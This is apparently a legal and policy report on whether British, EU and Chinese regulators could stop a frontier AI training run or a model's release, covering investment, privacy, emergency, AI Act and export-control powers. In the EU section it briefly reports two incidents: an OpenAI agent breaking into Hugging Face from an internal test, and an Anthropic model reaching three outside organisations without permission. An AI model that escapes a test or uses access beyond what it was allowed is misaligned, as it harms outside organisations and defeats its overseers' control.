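The National Security and Investment Act 2021 is the most promising law in normal times. It lets ministers examine a deal that gives somebody control of a company or an asset, and block it, unwind it or attach conditions. Buyers of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including parts of AI, must notify the government before completing a purchase. Ministers could use the act to stop a foreign company from buying a British AI laboratory, but not to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because the act covers only deals made since November 2020.

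The act's rules on assets are broader. An asset can be land, equipment, or an idea with economic value, and gaining control of it includes gaining the right to use it. In July 2022 ministers used these rules to block the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a company in Beijing. In principle they could also review a developer's purchase of 50,000 chips for a British data centre, or a licence to use another company's model. During the review, they could issue an interim order preventing anyone from using the chips. Breaching such an order can lead to up to five years in prison, or a fine of up to 5% of worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater.

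No government is known to have tried this against a training run, and it would be hard to justify. The danger must come from the deal itself, so ministers would have to explain why this company's purchase of these chips was dangerous. They can examine a deal up to five years after it happens, but only within six months of learning about it. If the developer had openly bought its chips two years earlier, it would be too late to review the purchase.

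Data protection law has already affected AI training in Britain. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on the public posts of British Facebook and Instagram users after the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, asked it to. Meta resumed in September after making it easier for users to object. The regulator can also inspect a company and order it to stop using personal data unlawfully. Frontier models learn from huge collections of web pages full of personal data, so such an order could badly disrupt a training run. But a developer that complied with privacy law could keep training, however dangerous its model, and a court could strike down an order if the regulator's real purpose was to prevent superintelligence.

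The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that prohibit an activity or seize property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, be happening or about to happen, and be one that ordinary laws would be too slow or too weak to deal with. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30, though ministers can make new ones. The act is broad enough to shut down a data centre, and may be the only existing British law that clearly is. However, as with section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to show that a half-trained model was about to cause a disaster. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying is three months, and executives who expected to change the world might well risk that.

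| Law | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Sale of an AI company; perhaps the use of newly bought chips | A run on chips the developer has openly owned for years |
| Data protection law | Unlawful training on personal data | Training on lawfully used data |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | British access to some chatbots and search services | Training or internal use |
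| Export control law | Transfer abroad of technology on the control list | A run that stays in Britain |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Almost any activity in Britain, for 30 days at a time | A run that ministers can't link to an imminent emergency |

### Developers abroad, and one in London

Parliament can pass laws that apply abroad without being able to enforce them there. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings observed in the 1930s that Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. French police would not enforce that law, and the October clause has the same difficulty. It may apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, but the committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the best models and are beyond Britain's jurisdictional reach.

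Google DeepMind is the exception, because its headquarters, its chief executive and many of its researchers are in London. British police could search its offices, and a court could jail a director who defied an order. That would be enough to get documents and testimony about a training run, including its size and what the company expected from it. It might not be enough to stop the run, because DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's chips, which are mostly in other countries, and its large teams in California could continue from the last checkpoint. An order would take the London researchers off the project, which might cause a serious delay. But Google would then have a strong reason to move them abroad, so a second order would probably bind far fewer people.

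OpenAI and Anthropic both have London offices, so British courts could fine their local companies and seize those companies' property. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, so the penalty would in practice be limited to what OpenAI and Anthropic own or earn in Britain. A threat to close the British market to them would also be weak, because Britain accounts for only a little over 3% of the world economy.

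An order would achieve least against Chinese developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. They have little property in Britain to seize, and nobody can recall their models. Officials could still give orders to the British companies that host these models or build products on them, and those are likely to be the only orders that anyone obeys. The committee warns that these models are cheap and easy to adopt, so foreign systems could become widespread in the British economy.

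The government has more control over chips that are in Britain. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. At 40% of their peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about 53 days. The government funds Isambard-AI and could stop a run by withdrawing the computing time it had allocated. It could also send police to a private data centre to enforce a court order, regardless of who owned the company renting the chips. A British training ban would therefore be fairly effective at preventing frontier training in Britain, but it would not prevent it in the countries where most of it happens.

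### Would compulsion cost Britain early access?

Smith argues that Britain depends on the companies more than they depend on it. Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own, so its businesses and security services rely on American and Chinese models. In the week the government tabled its clause, researchers using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites. A country that gets new models late will also be late to find such flaws, and attackers elsewhere may already know about them.

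Narayan's October statement shows that the government itself now depends on these models. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments and other public bodies, and the government is extending the work. A developer that reacted to an inspection by withholding its next model from Britain would set back that work.

The best figures on delays come from a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which Smith cites. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith attributes these delays to regulatory friction, but Britain has no law on frontier models, so such a law can't explain its 7%. If new powers made Britain as unattractive as the EU, developers would delay or withhold about four more releases in every hundred. That increase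 is modest. But a month without the best model for finding software flaws could do more harm than the absence of four image generators, and the percentages don't measure how long the delays lasted or how important the models were.

The figures also cover public releases, whereas AISI needs access before release. A developer could sell its model in Britain on the same day as in America and still give AISI only the legal minimum, leaving the safeguards on and providing no engineer to answer questions. The risk of such minimal cooperation is a better argument against compulsion than the delayed releases are.

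But AISI can lose its voluntary access at any time, as it did for about 17 days in September. Getting it back took weeks of diplomacy. According to Narayan, ministers worked with the companies and the US government to retain access, including at a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, though Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, whose developer has the most to lose in Britain.

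A legal duty would at least have changed the position of OpenAI and Anthropic in September. If they had been required to submit models to AISI before selling them in Britain, they could have told Washington that they would lose British customers by refusing. They might still have complied with the White House and released the models in Britain a few weeks late. A government worried about a dangerous release would prefer that delay to an untested model arriving on time. But Britain could not use the same condition on sales to control a training run, because the developer is not yet asking to sell anything there.

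## Do the EU AI Office's powers reach training, or only models on the market?

The EU already sets legal conditions for selling a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand a developer's documents, examine its models, require it to take one off the market, and fine it for refusing. But these powers depend on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. No article of the AI Act expressly lets the Office order a company to stop training a model that it has not yet released there, whether the training takes place inside or outside the EU. The Act gives developers some duties during training, and the Office can punish them for breaching those duties once the model is on sale.

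Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to SpringLex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*. A French or German regulator worried about a model would have to ask the Commission to act.

### From a letter to a recall

The Office would normally start by asking a developer for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, lets it require the developer to hand over its technical documents and anything else needed to check compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, those documents describe the training process, the computing resources and the energy used. Officials can therefore check how much compute a developer used to train a finished model.

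Under *Article 92*, the Office can itself evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It must first consult a board of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a procedural law of 20 July 2026, lets officials demand the model's parameters, its source code, the machines that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that it can't see what they are testing.

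The Office may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with any developer in the previous 12 months. This could make recruitment difficult, because the people who know how to test frontier models mostly learned by working with the companies that build them.

The Office's strongest powers come from Article 93 of the AI Act. Under it, the Office can require a developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined, so in practice they are orders. The article sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be to justify a recall, and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate".

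Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* applies this ceiling equally to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information, refusing access and ignoring a required measure. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, mistakenly gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access.

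Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion would risk €900 million, close to the cost of one training run of 10^27 operations. But a start-up with billions from investors and hardly any sales would risk only €15 million. Nobody would go to prison, and Article 101 does not give the Commission a clear power to impose daily penalties until the company obeys.

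### Inspections of AI products

The Office has stronger powers over AI systems, meaning the products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. These powers come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data, question its staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For the developer with €30 billion in annual turnover, that is about €4 million a day, less than half the maximum under the American FRONTIER Act.

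Inspectors investigating a chatbot could well come across evidence of a training run, but they could not use these powers to halt it. They may seal premises only during the inspection and only to the extent it requires. The power of entry covers the premises of the company under investigation, so a developer that rented chips from a cloud provider could argue that it does not extend to the provider's data centre.

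### When is a model on the market?

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. According to the Commission's FAQ, placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside another product, for example. It also includes using a model internally for work that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to answer its European customers' questions would therefore have placed it on the market.

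Before that point, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model (Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, says the exclusion also covers research aimed at making a product, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A training run is development in the ordinary sense of the word.

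However, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer of a model above the 10^25 threshold must notify the Commission during development, assess and reduce serious risks, including those from development itself, and protect the model from theft.

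The most natural way to reconcile these rules is to treat the duties during training as conditions of a later sale. A company that means to sell its model in Europe has to do the safety work while training it, and the Office can check afterwards whether it did. If the company never sells the model there, the Office has nothing to enforce. The Commission might read the Act more broadly, but its guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

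The Office has a better argument when a developer continues training a model that is already on sale. The exclusion for work before release no longer applies, and the guidelines treat later training by the same company as part of the same lifecycle. If an evaluation found a serious risk, the Office could plausibly require a pause in that training as a way to reduce the risk. This is the closest the Act comes to a stop order for training. The developer could avoid the pause by starting a new model from scratch, though that would take far more time and compute.

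### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI could use GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it to the public, and examines whether the Act covers such use. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The Office's powers arguably reach a model that its developer uses only in-house. An in-house agent that writes code is an AI system, because it combines a model with the software that lets it act. The Act covers a system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", and under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into such a system. If this argument is right, the Office could demand to examine a research agent that no customer had ever used.

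But Recital 97 also says that the duties do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer would say that its research agent fits this description. The Office could reply that agents are essential if they write most of the code for the company's next product. The words "in the Union" are another obstacle, because most of OpenAI's engineers work in San Francisco, unlike Mistral's, who work in Paris.

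The developer might also rely on the Act's exclusion for models made and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exclusion is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. A company that used an agent to design its next commercial model would have trouble qualifying. Pistillo regards the wider question as open. Even if the Office won, the company could keep using the agent as long as it assessed and reduced the agent's risks.

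The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the Act, deals with internal use indirectly. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of serious risk. Companies that sign it must tell the Office how they have used a model, including to develop other models, and outline their plans for developing that model over the next six months. This could give officials early notice of some training, but only for models the Act already covers.

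Signatories also promise to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This promise could stop a training run, but the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares, and Meta has not. The Office must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. According to Christoph, companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

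### Could the Office stop a particular run?

| Training run | Could the Office stop it? |
|---|---|
| New model in a French data centre, for sale in the EU | Probably not, but it could block the sale |
| New model in Texas, for sale in the EU | Probably not, but it could block the sale |
| Further training of a model already on sale in the EU | Perhaps, after an evaluation finds a serious risk |
| New model in France, for sale only outside the EU | Almost certainly not |
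| New model in Texas, never offered in the EU | No |

The location of the chips makes little difference to the Office's powers, but it matters more to national governments. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so France could probably pass a law against dangerous training runs and send its police to a data centre in France, which the Office could not do on its behalf.

A threat to block a model's sale in the EU could still influence its training. Under the procedural law, the Commission can keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure before opening formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence shows, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. A company that expected a large part of its income from Europe might change its plans partway through training,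 though it could also give up those sales and continue.

This interim power may also be open to legal challenge. The Act's articles authorising the procedural law let the Commission set "detailed arrangements", and a developer could argue that keeping a model off the market is a new power rather than an arrangement. The Commission would presumably answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's sale, but no court has ruled on the question.

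### How long would a decision take?

WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, reports that the Office has called informal "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool. Before using a formal power, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer explains its tests and safeguards. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks its promise.

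The Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can speed up action by sending the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and the Office can then evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its own work. But it only advises, and the Office decides what to do.

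Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. These limits give the Commission ample time to punish a past breach, but they are far too long for deciding whether a 90-day training run should continue.

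A developer can challenge any decision in the EU's courts, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend a decision, but the developer can ask the court to suspend it. Appeals can take years. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave its final judgment in September 2024.

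The best evidence of the Commission's own speed comes from the Digital Services Act, which has applied to large online platforms since August 2023. Christoph notes that the Commission opened several cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. It opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. In those two years, a developer could have completed nearly eight 90-day training runs one after another, and at METR's latest doubling time, the length of task that the best models can complete would have grown about 90-fold.

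The Commission has also acted much faster. In April 2024 it opened a case over a scheme that paid users of TikTok Lite, a small version of the video app, for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the scheme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended it two days later. TikTok then promised to withdraw the scheme, and in August, 105 days after the case began, the Commission made that promise binding. So a threat of interim measures can work within a week if the company doesn't care much about the product. It is unlikely to work as well on a company's most valuable model. The Commission also had more staff for those cases than the AI Office has, and years of experience in competition law.

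### What the Office has done since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 makes an answer compulsory. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about how they manage serious risks.

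Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says that over 30 companies received requests. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives the same figure and says that the Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, but did not name the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The requests are therefore certain, but the figure rests on press reports of what the Commission said. Some of the letters concerned copyright, so the Commission may have asked far fewer companies about dangerous models.

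The Commission toughened its language in September, after reports about OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned two incidents. In one, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The Office made the requests after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

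Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Because the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test, OpenAI could argue that Article 2(8) excludes it. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agent did reach a real company's systems. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agent to escape. The Office might do better to ask how OpenAI secures the models it already sells in Europe. If the courts let the Office examine an accident during internal testing, they might also let it examine a training run, but they would still have to find a power to stop one.

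By early December the Office was not known to have begun a formal evaluation under its new powers, opened proceedings towards a fine or required any developer to restrict a model. It had held those powers for only four months, so it is too early to conclude that it won't use them. It will also have to consider how the US government would respond. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law this summer, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

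### Strong powers over a market

Christoph calls the Office's powers "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI, which is fair if the comparison is limited to laws written for frontier models. The Office can demand parameters and source code from a developer on another continent, which no American or British official can do under a law made for that purpose. The American letter to Anthropic in June worked far faster, but it gave officials no right to examine anything.

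Critics can reply that the Act regulates a market and that a ban on development would need something else. The Act's first recital supports them, giving the law's purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market" (Council of the EU, 2024). The same sentence also mentions the development of AI systems, as well as their sale, so the drafters did not consider development beyond their reach. The Act nevertheless excludes work before release and gives the Office remedies that mostly concern sale.

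The critics' objection is weak against a ban on releasing superintelligence, because the EU could add the ban to the Act and the Office could use its existing powers to examine models and have them withdrawn. The objection is right about a ban on training, since the EU would have to pass a new law. It might have difficulty justifying that law under the treaty article on the internal market, the basis for most of the AI Act. In 2000 the Court of Justice struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising because that article does not give the EU a general power to regulate. Four years later the court upheld a ban on selling a type of oral tobacco, partly because different national bans were disrupting trade. The EU could make a similar argument for a common ban on large training runs if several member states banned them in different ways, though the argument would be hardest to make for a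 model that its developer never meant to sell.

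## Could China's regulators halt a training run?

Chinese regulators, like the EU's AI Office, have their clearest powers over AI that reaches the public. A company needs official clearance before it offers a chatbot in China, but no published rule requires it to get permission to train a model or names an agency that could halt the training. China's leaders could instead use broad laws on national security and emergencies, or simply tell the company to stop. They would first have to learn about the run, and somebody would have to persuade them that it was dangerous.

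### Which agency could stop what?

China has no general AI law. Its regulators prefer to write a separate rule for each new technology, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. The national legislature put AI on its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft. For now, each agency relies mostly on laws about the internet, investment, trade or security.

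| Agency | Responsibility | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Public AI services | A chatbot, under the 2023 generative AI rules |
| Industry ministry | Technical standards and telecoms licences | An unlicensed data-centre business, under telecoms rules |
| State planning commission | Data-centre projects and investment | A new data centre, under energy rules; a foreign takeover, under investment law |
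| Ministry of Public Security (the police) | Network security and cybercrime | Business that seriously endangers networks or data, under the cyber and data security laws |
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage and state security | Use of equipment that endangers national security, under the Counter-Espionage Law |
| Commerce ministry | Exports | Transfer of listed technology abroad, under the Foreign Trade Law |

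The industry ministry and the planning commission influence data centres mainly before they open. Once a site is running lawfully, neither has an obvious legal reason to object to another training run there. Both must also promote AI, so they would probably be reluctant to halt a leading developer.

The two security ministries can act directly on the computers used for training. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, state security officers may inspect an organisation's electronic equipment and order the organisation to remove any danger to national security. If it refuses, or the danger remains, they can seal or seize the equipment. Officers would have a good case for switching off a data centre if they found foreign spies stealing a model's parameters, but a much weaker case for stopping a well-guarded training run only because it was very large.

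Two other laws are broad enough to cover almost any activity. The National Security Law of 2015 provides for official review of key technologies and other major activities that may affect national security. The Emergency Response Law lets governments suspend business activities that could make an emergency worse, and a national plan from 2025 includes AI security incidents among the emergencies for which officials must prepare. Neither law mentions training runs, and there is no public record of officials using either against one. A developer could sue the agency that issued such an order, but Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership and are unlikely to overrule the Party on national security.

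Chinese officials often get companies to comply without a formal order. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, without publishing an instruction. It could presumably make the same companies stop a training run if it knew about the run.

### How the CAC clears a chatbot

The CAC controls AI services mainly through a filing process. A developer must complete it before launching a service that is open to the public in China and has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". In practice, that covers nearly any general chatbot.

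The developer first tests its own model or pays somebody else to test it. TC260, the standards committee, published the requirements in 2024, and they later became a recommended national standard. They list 31 risks, such as answers that incite subversion, discriminate against a group or infringe somebody's rights. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Staff also write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer 90% acceptably. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

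The developer then sends its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the CAC's office in its province. Officials there read the documents and try the service. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again and issues a filing number. An app that merely calls a model already on file needs only a local registration.

Officials can also send an application back. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the CAC's team had carried out its audit in the company's conference room. The company failed the first time for reasons it did not understand and passed the second time, after months. The CAC publishes a list of the services it has cleared but not of those it has refused, so outsiders can't tell how often it refuses or why.

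By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Local offices had registered another 435 apps. The 2025 total works out to about 37 national filings a month, so the CAC has a lot of practice in making AI companies submit documents and wait for permission. But it still has to look for companies that skip the process. In April 2026 it began a national enforcement campaign whose targets included unfiled services, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints about AI, Legal 500 reports.

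Once a service is running, the CAC can demand an explanation of its training data and algorithms. If the company breaks the rules and does not fix the violation, the CAC can order it to suspend the service.

### Do any rules reach training or internal use?

The 2023 rules do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a model well ahead of all others and use it to design its successor without filing anything with the CAC. Publishing a model's parameters on a foreign website may not count as offering a service in China either. But developers of open-weight models usually also run a public chatbot, which they have to file.

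Rules on research ethics come closer to covering training. On 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued measures for the ethical review of AI research, as Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* explains. Most projects go to an ethics committee set up by the organisation doing the research. According to Legal 500, three kinds of high-risk project may also need review by outside experts: systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings.

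China's 2023 general rules on research ethics let a committee refuse to approve a project, or suspend or end one already under way, so an ethics committee might have the formal power to halt a training run. But the developer appoints the committee, which makes it a poor check on a project the developer badly wants to finish. The list of high-risk projects, which need review by outside experts, is also poorly suited to enforcing a ban. A frontier chatbot probably affects public opinion enough to qualify, but a model trained only to write code and run AI experiments might not need outside review. If Chinese officials wanted to control training, they could start by adding very large runs to the list and giving the outside experts the final decision.

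### Plans to test for dangerous abilities

Officials have begun to plan for the risks that most worry supporters of a ban. The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, contains more than 30 measures for different stages of a model's life, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. They include kill switches and, for the research stage, a way to return to an earlier version of a model. The framework is a technical document without legal force, so a developer can lawfully ignore all of these measures, but Legal 500 notes that it has already influenced later rules and standards.

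On 18 May 2026 CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*. This could be useful for a ban if CNCERT tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, because the results would give officials evidence for a capability threshold. Testing only how well models resist attacks would not help much.

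At a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 29 June, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for better rules on AI ethics, testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) concluded that "Beijing is getting ready to gate model releases". That reading is reasonable, because a product normally needs its certificate before it goes on sale. But for the same reason, certification would probably come too late to affect training. By early December, there was no public sign that the government had turned the plan into compulsory tests of dangerous abilities.

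Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model AI law with a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities. The draft has no legal effect, but the legislature could adopt the idea and require a licence for large training runs.

### The October export proposal

The commerce ministry has done the most to define a frontier model in numbers. On 16 October, the ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Public comment closed on 15 November, and the ministries are not known to have adopted a final version. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits and need a licence to export those it restricts, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains.

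The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of agents for critical infrastructure, defence and core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The restricted category matters more for frontier models in general. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, it would cover the core technology of any large model that meets one of these conditions:

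- It takes at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The compute threshold is the same as California's and New York's, and the threshold for parameters catches models that the compute threshold would miss. Many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 60 billion of them at a time, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The training then takes

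6 × (6 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

or about a ninth of the compute threshold. The ranking condition adjusts itself as models improve, which the EU's fixed threshold does not. But it would be of little use for a ban on training, because a developer can't know in advance where its model will rank.

The draft also sets capability thresholds for agents. One covers an agent that can break a task into at least 20 steps and succeed at 90% or more of them. If the steps were independent, an agent that only just met this threshold would complete the whole task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The threshold is therefore fairly low, but officials could test an agent against it.

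Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology or licenses it abroad, when the company comes under foreign ownership or control, and whenever the ministry asks. The company must state the recipient, destination, technology, purpose and expected price. The ministry said in a reply published as 第一财经's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026) that the company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list.

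From these forms, officials would learn which models Chinese companies are selling abroad and to whom. They would learn little about how dangerous a model is and nothing about models that stay in China. They would also often miss foreign use. The controls would not cover access through an app, a website or a programming interface, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an account by 谢 and 黄 (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua.

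Open-weight releases would get almost immediate licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. Developers would still have to apply, so officials would learn of a major open-weight release shortly before it happened, and they could later make the licence harder to get. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) began closed-door talks on tighter rules in June. One option was to keep the most capable future models inside China.

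The export rules could also help officials prevent a halted run from continuing abroad. The ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Sending a checkpoint to a data centre in Malaysia would seem to qualify, if the catalogue covered the model. A half-trained model might not yet have used 10^26 operations or earned a place in any ranking, but a parameter threshold could still cover it, because its developer fixes the number of parameters before training begins. The ministry plans to make licences easy to get for Chinese companies that deploy models on their own clouds overseas, and it would have to withhold these licences from a developer under a stop order.

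### The Manus case

The government's action against the AI company Manus is the best recent evidence of how fast Chinese agencies can act. Manus developed a popular AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Several Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026, the planning commission's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. According to 荣, Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

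The government prevailed even though Manus had left China and the buyer was American. The parties could not appeal because the Foreign Investment Law makes such decisions final. New rules on investment abroad, in effect since 1 July, should make it harder for other AI companies to leave as Manus did. A developer trying to escape a Chinese ban on training would face the same rules.

But the prohibition came about four months after Meta announced the purchase, so a 90-day training run that began on the day of the announcement would have finished first. The ministries' task was also easier than halting a training run would be, because Meta had made its purchase public and no agency needed to run tests to see why the government might object to an American company buying Chinese technology.

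### Could China add capability tests to its content tests?

China already makes companies test their models for 31 kinds of unwanted content, and it could also make them test whether the models help with biological weapons. The CAC could add such tests to its existing procedure, which companies are used to obeying. It would not have to wait for a general AI law, because a 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law calls for stronger risk prevention and safety supervision of AI, which gives regulators a basis for new rules.

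Asia Society is more doubtful, because the agencies have competing interests and none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. Xi Jinping has also split responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. The CAC has other priorities, since its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

Chinese companies do not always give the state what it wants. Asia Society reports that firms resisted early efforts to inventory their data because the data is commercially valuable. They would have at least as much reason to hide how they train their best models.

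The optimists are probably right that China could require capability tests before release fairly soon, because the CAC would only have to add them to an existing process. Doing the tests well would take longer. An official with a list of questions can check whether a model will criticise the party, but checking whether it can break into a bank's systems takes a simulated network, a large token budget and skilled testers. The CAC could make developers run these tests themselves, as they do now for content, but it would still need experts who can tell a thorough test from a weak one. Like certification, the new tests would come too late to affect training.

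The divisions between agencies would matter less if Xi and his closest colleagues personally decided to stop a run. A warning from the CAC could reach them quickly, since Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees it. But no agency is known to be responsible for watching training runs and sending that warning. Officials who approve data centres, supervise cloud companies and hunt spies might each see part of the evidence, but they report to different leaders.

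China's security ministries publish very little about their dealings with AI developers, and informal orders usually become public only when somebody talks to a journalist. There is no public record of Chinese officials stopping a training run, but an order given by telephone might not leave one.

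## What would a body able to enforce a ban need?

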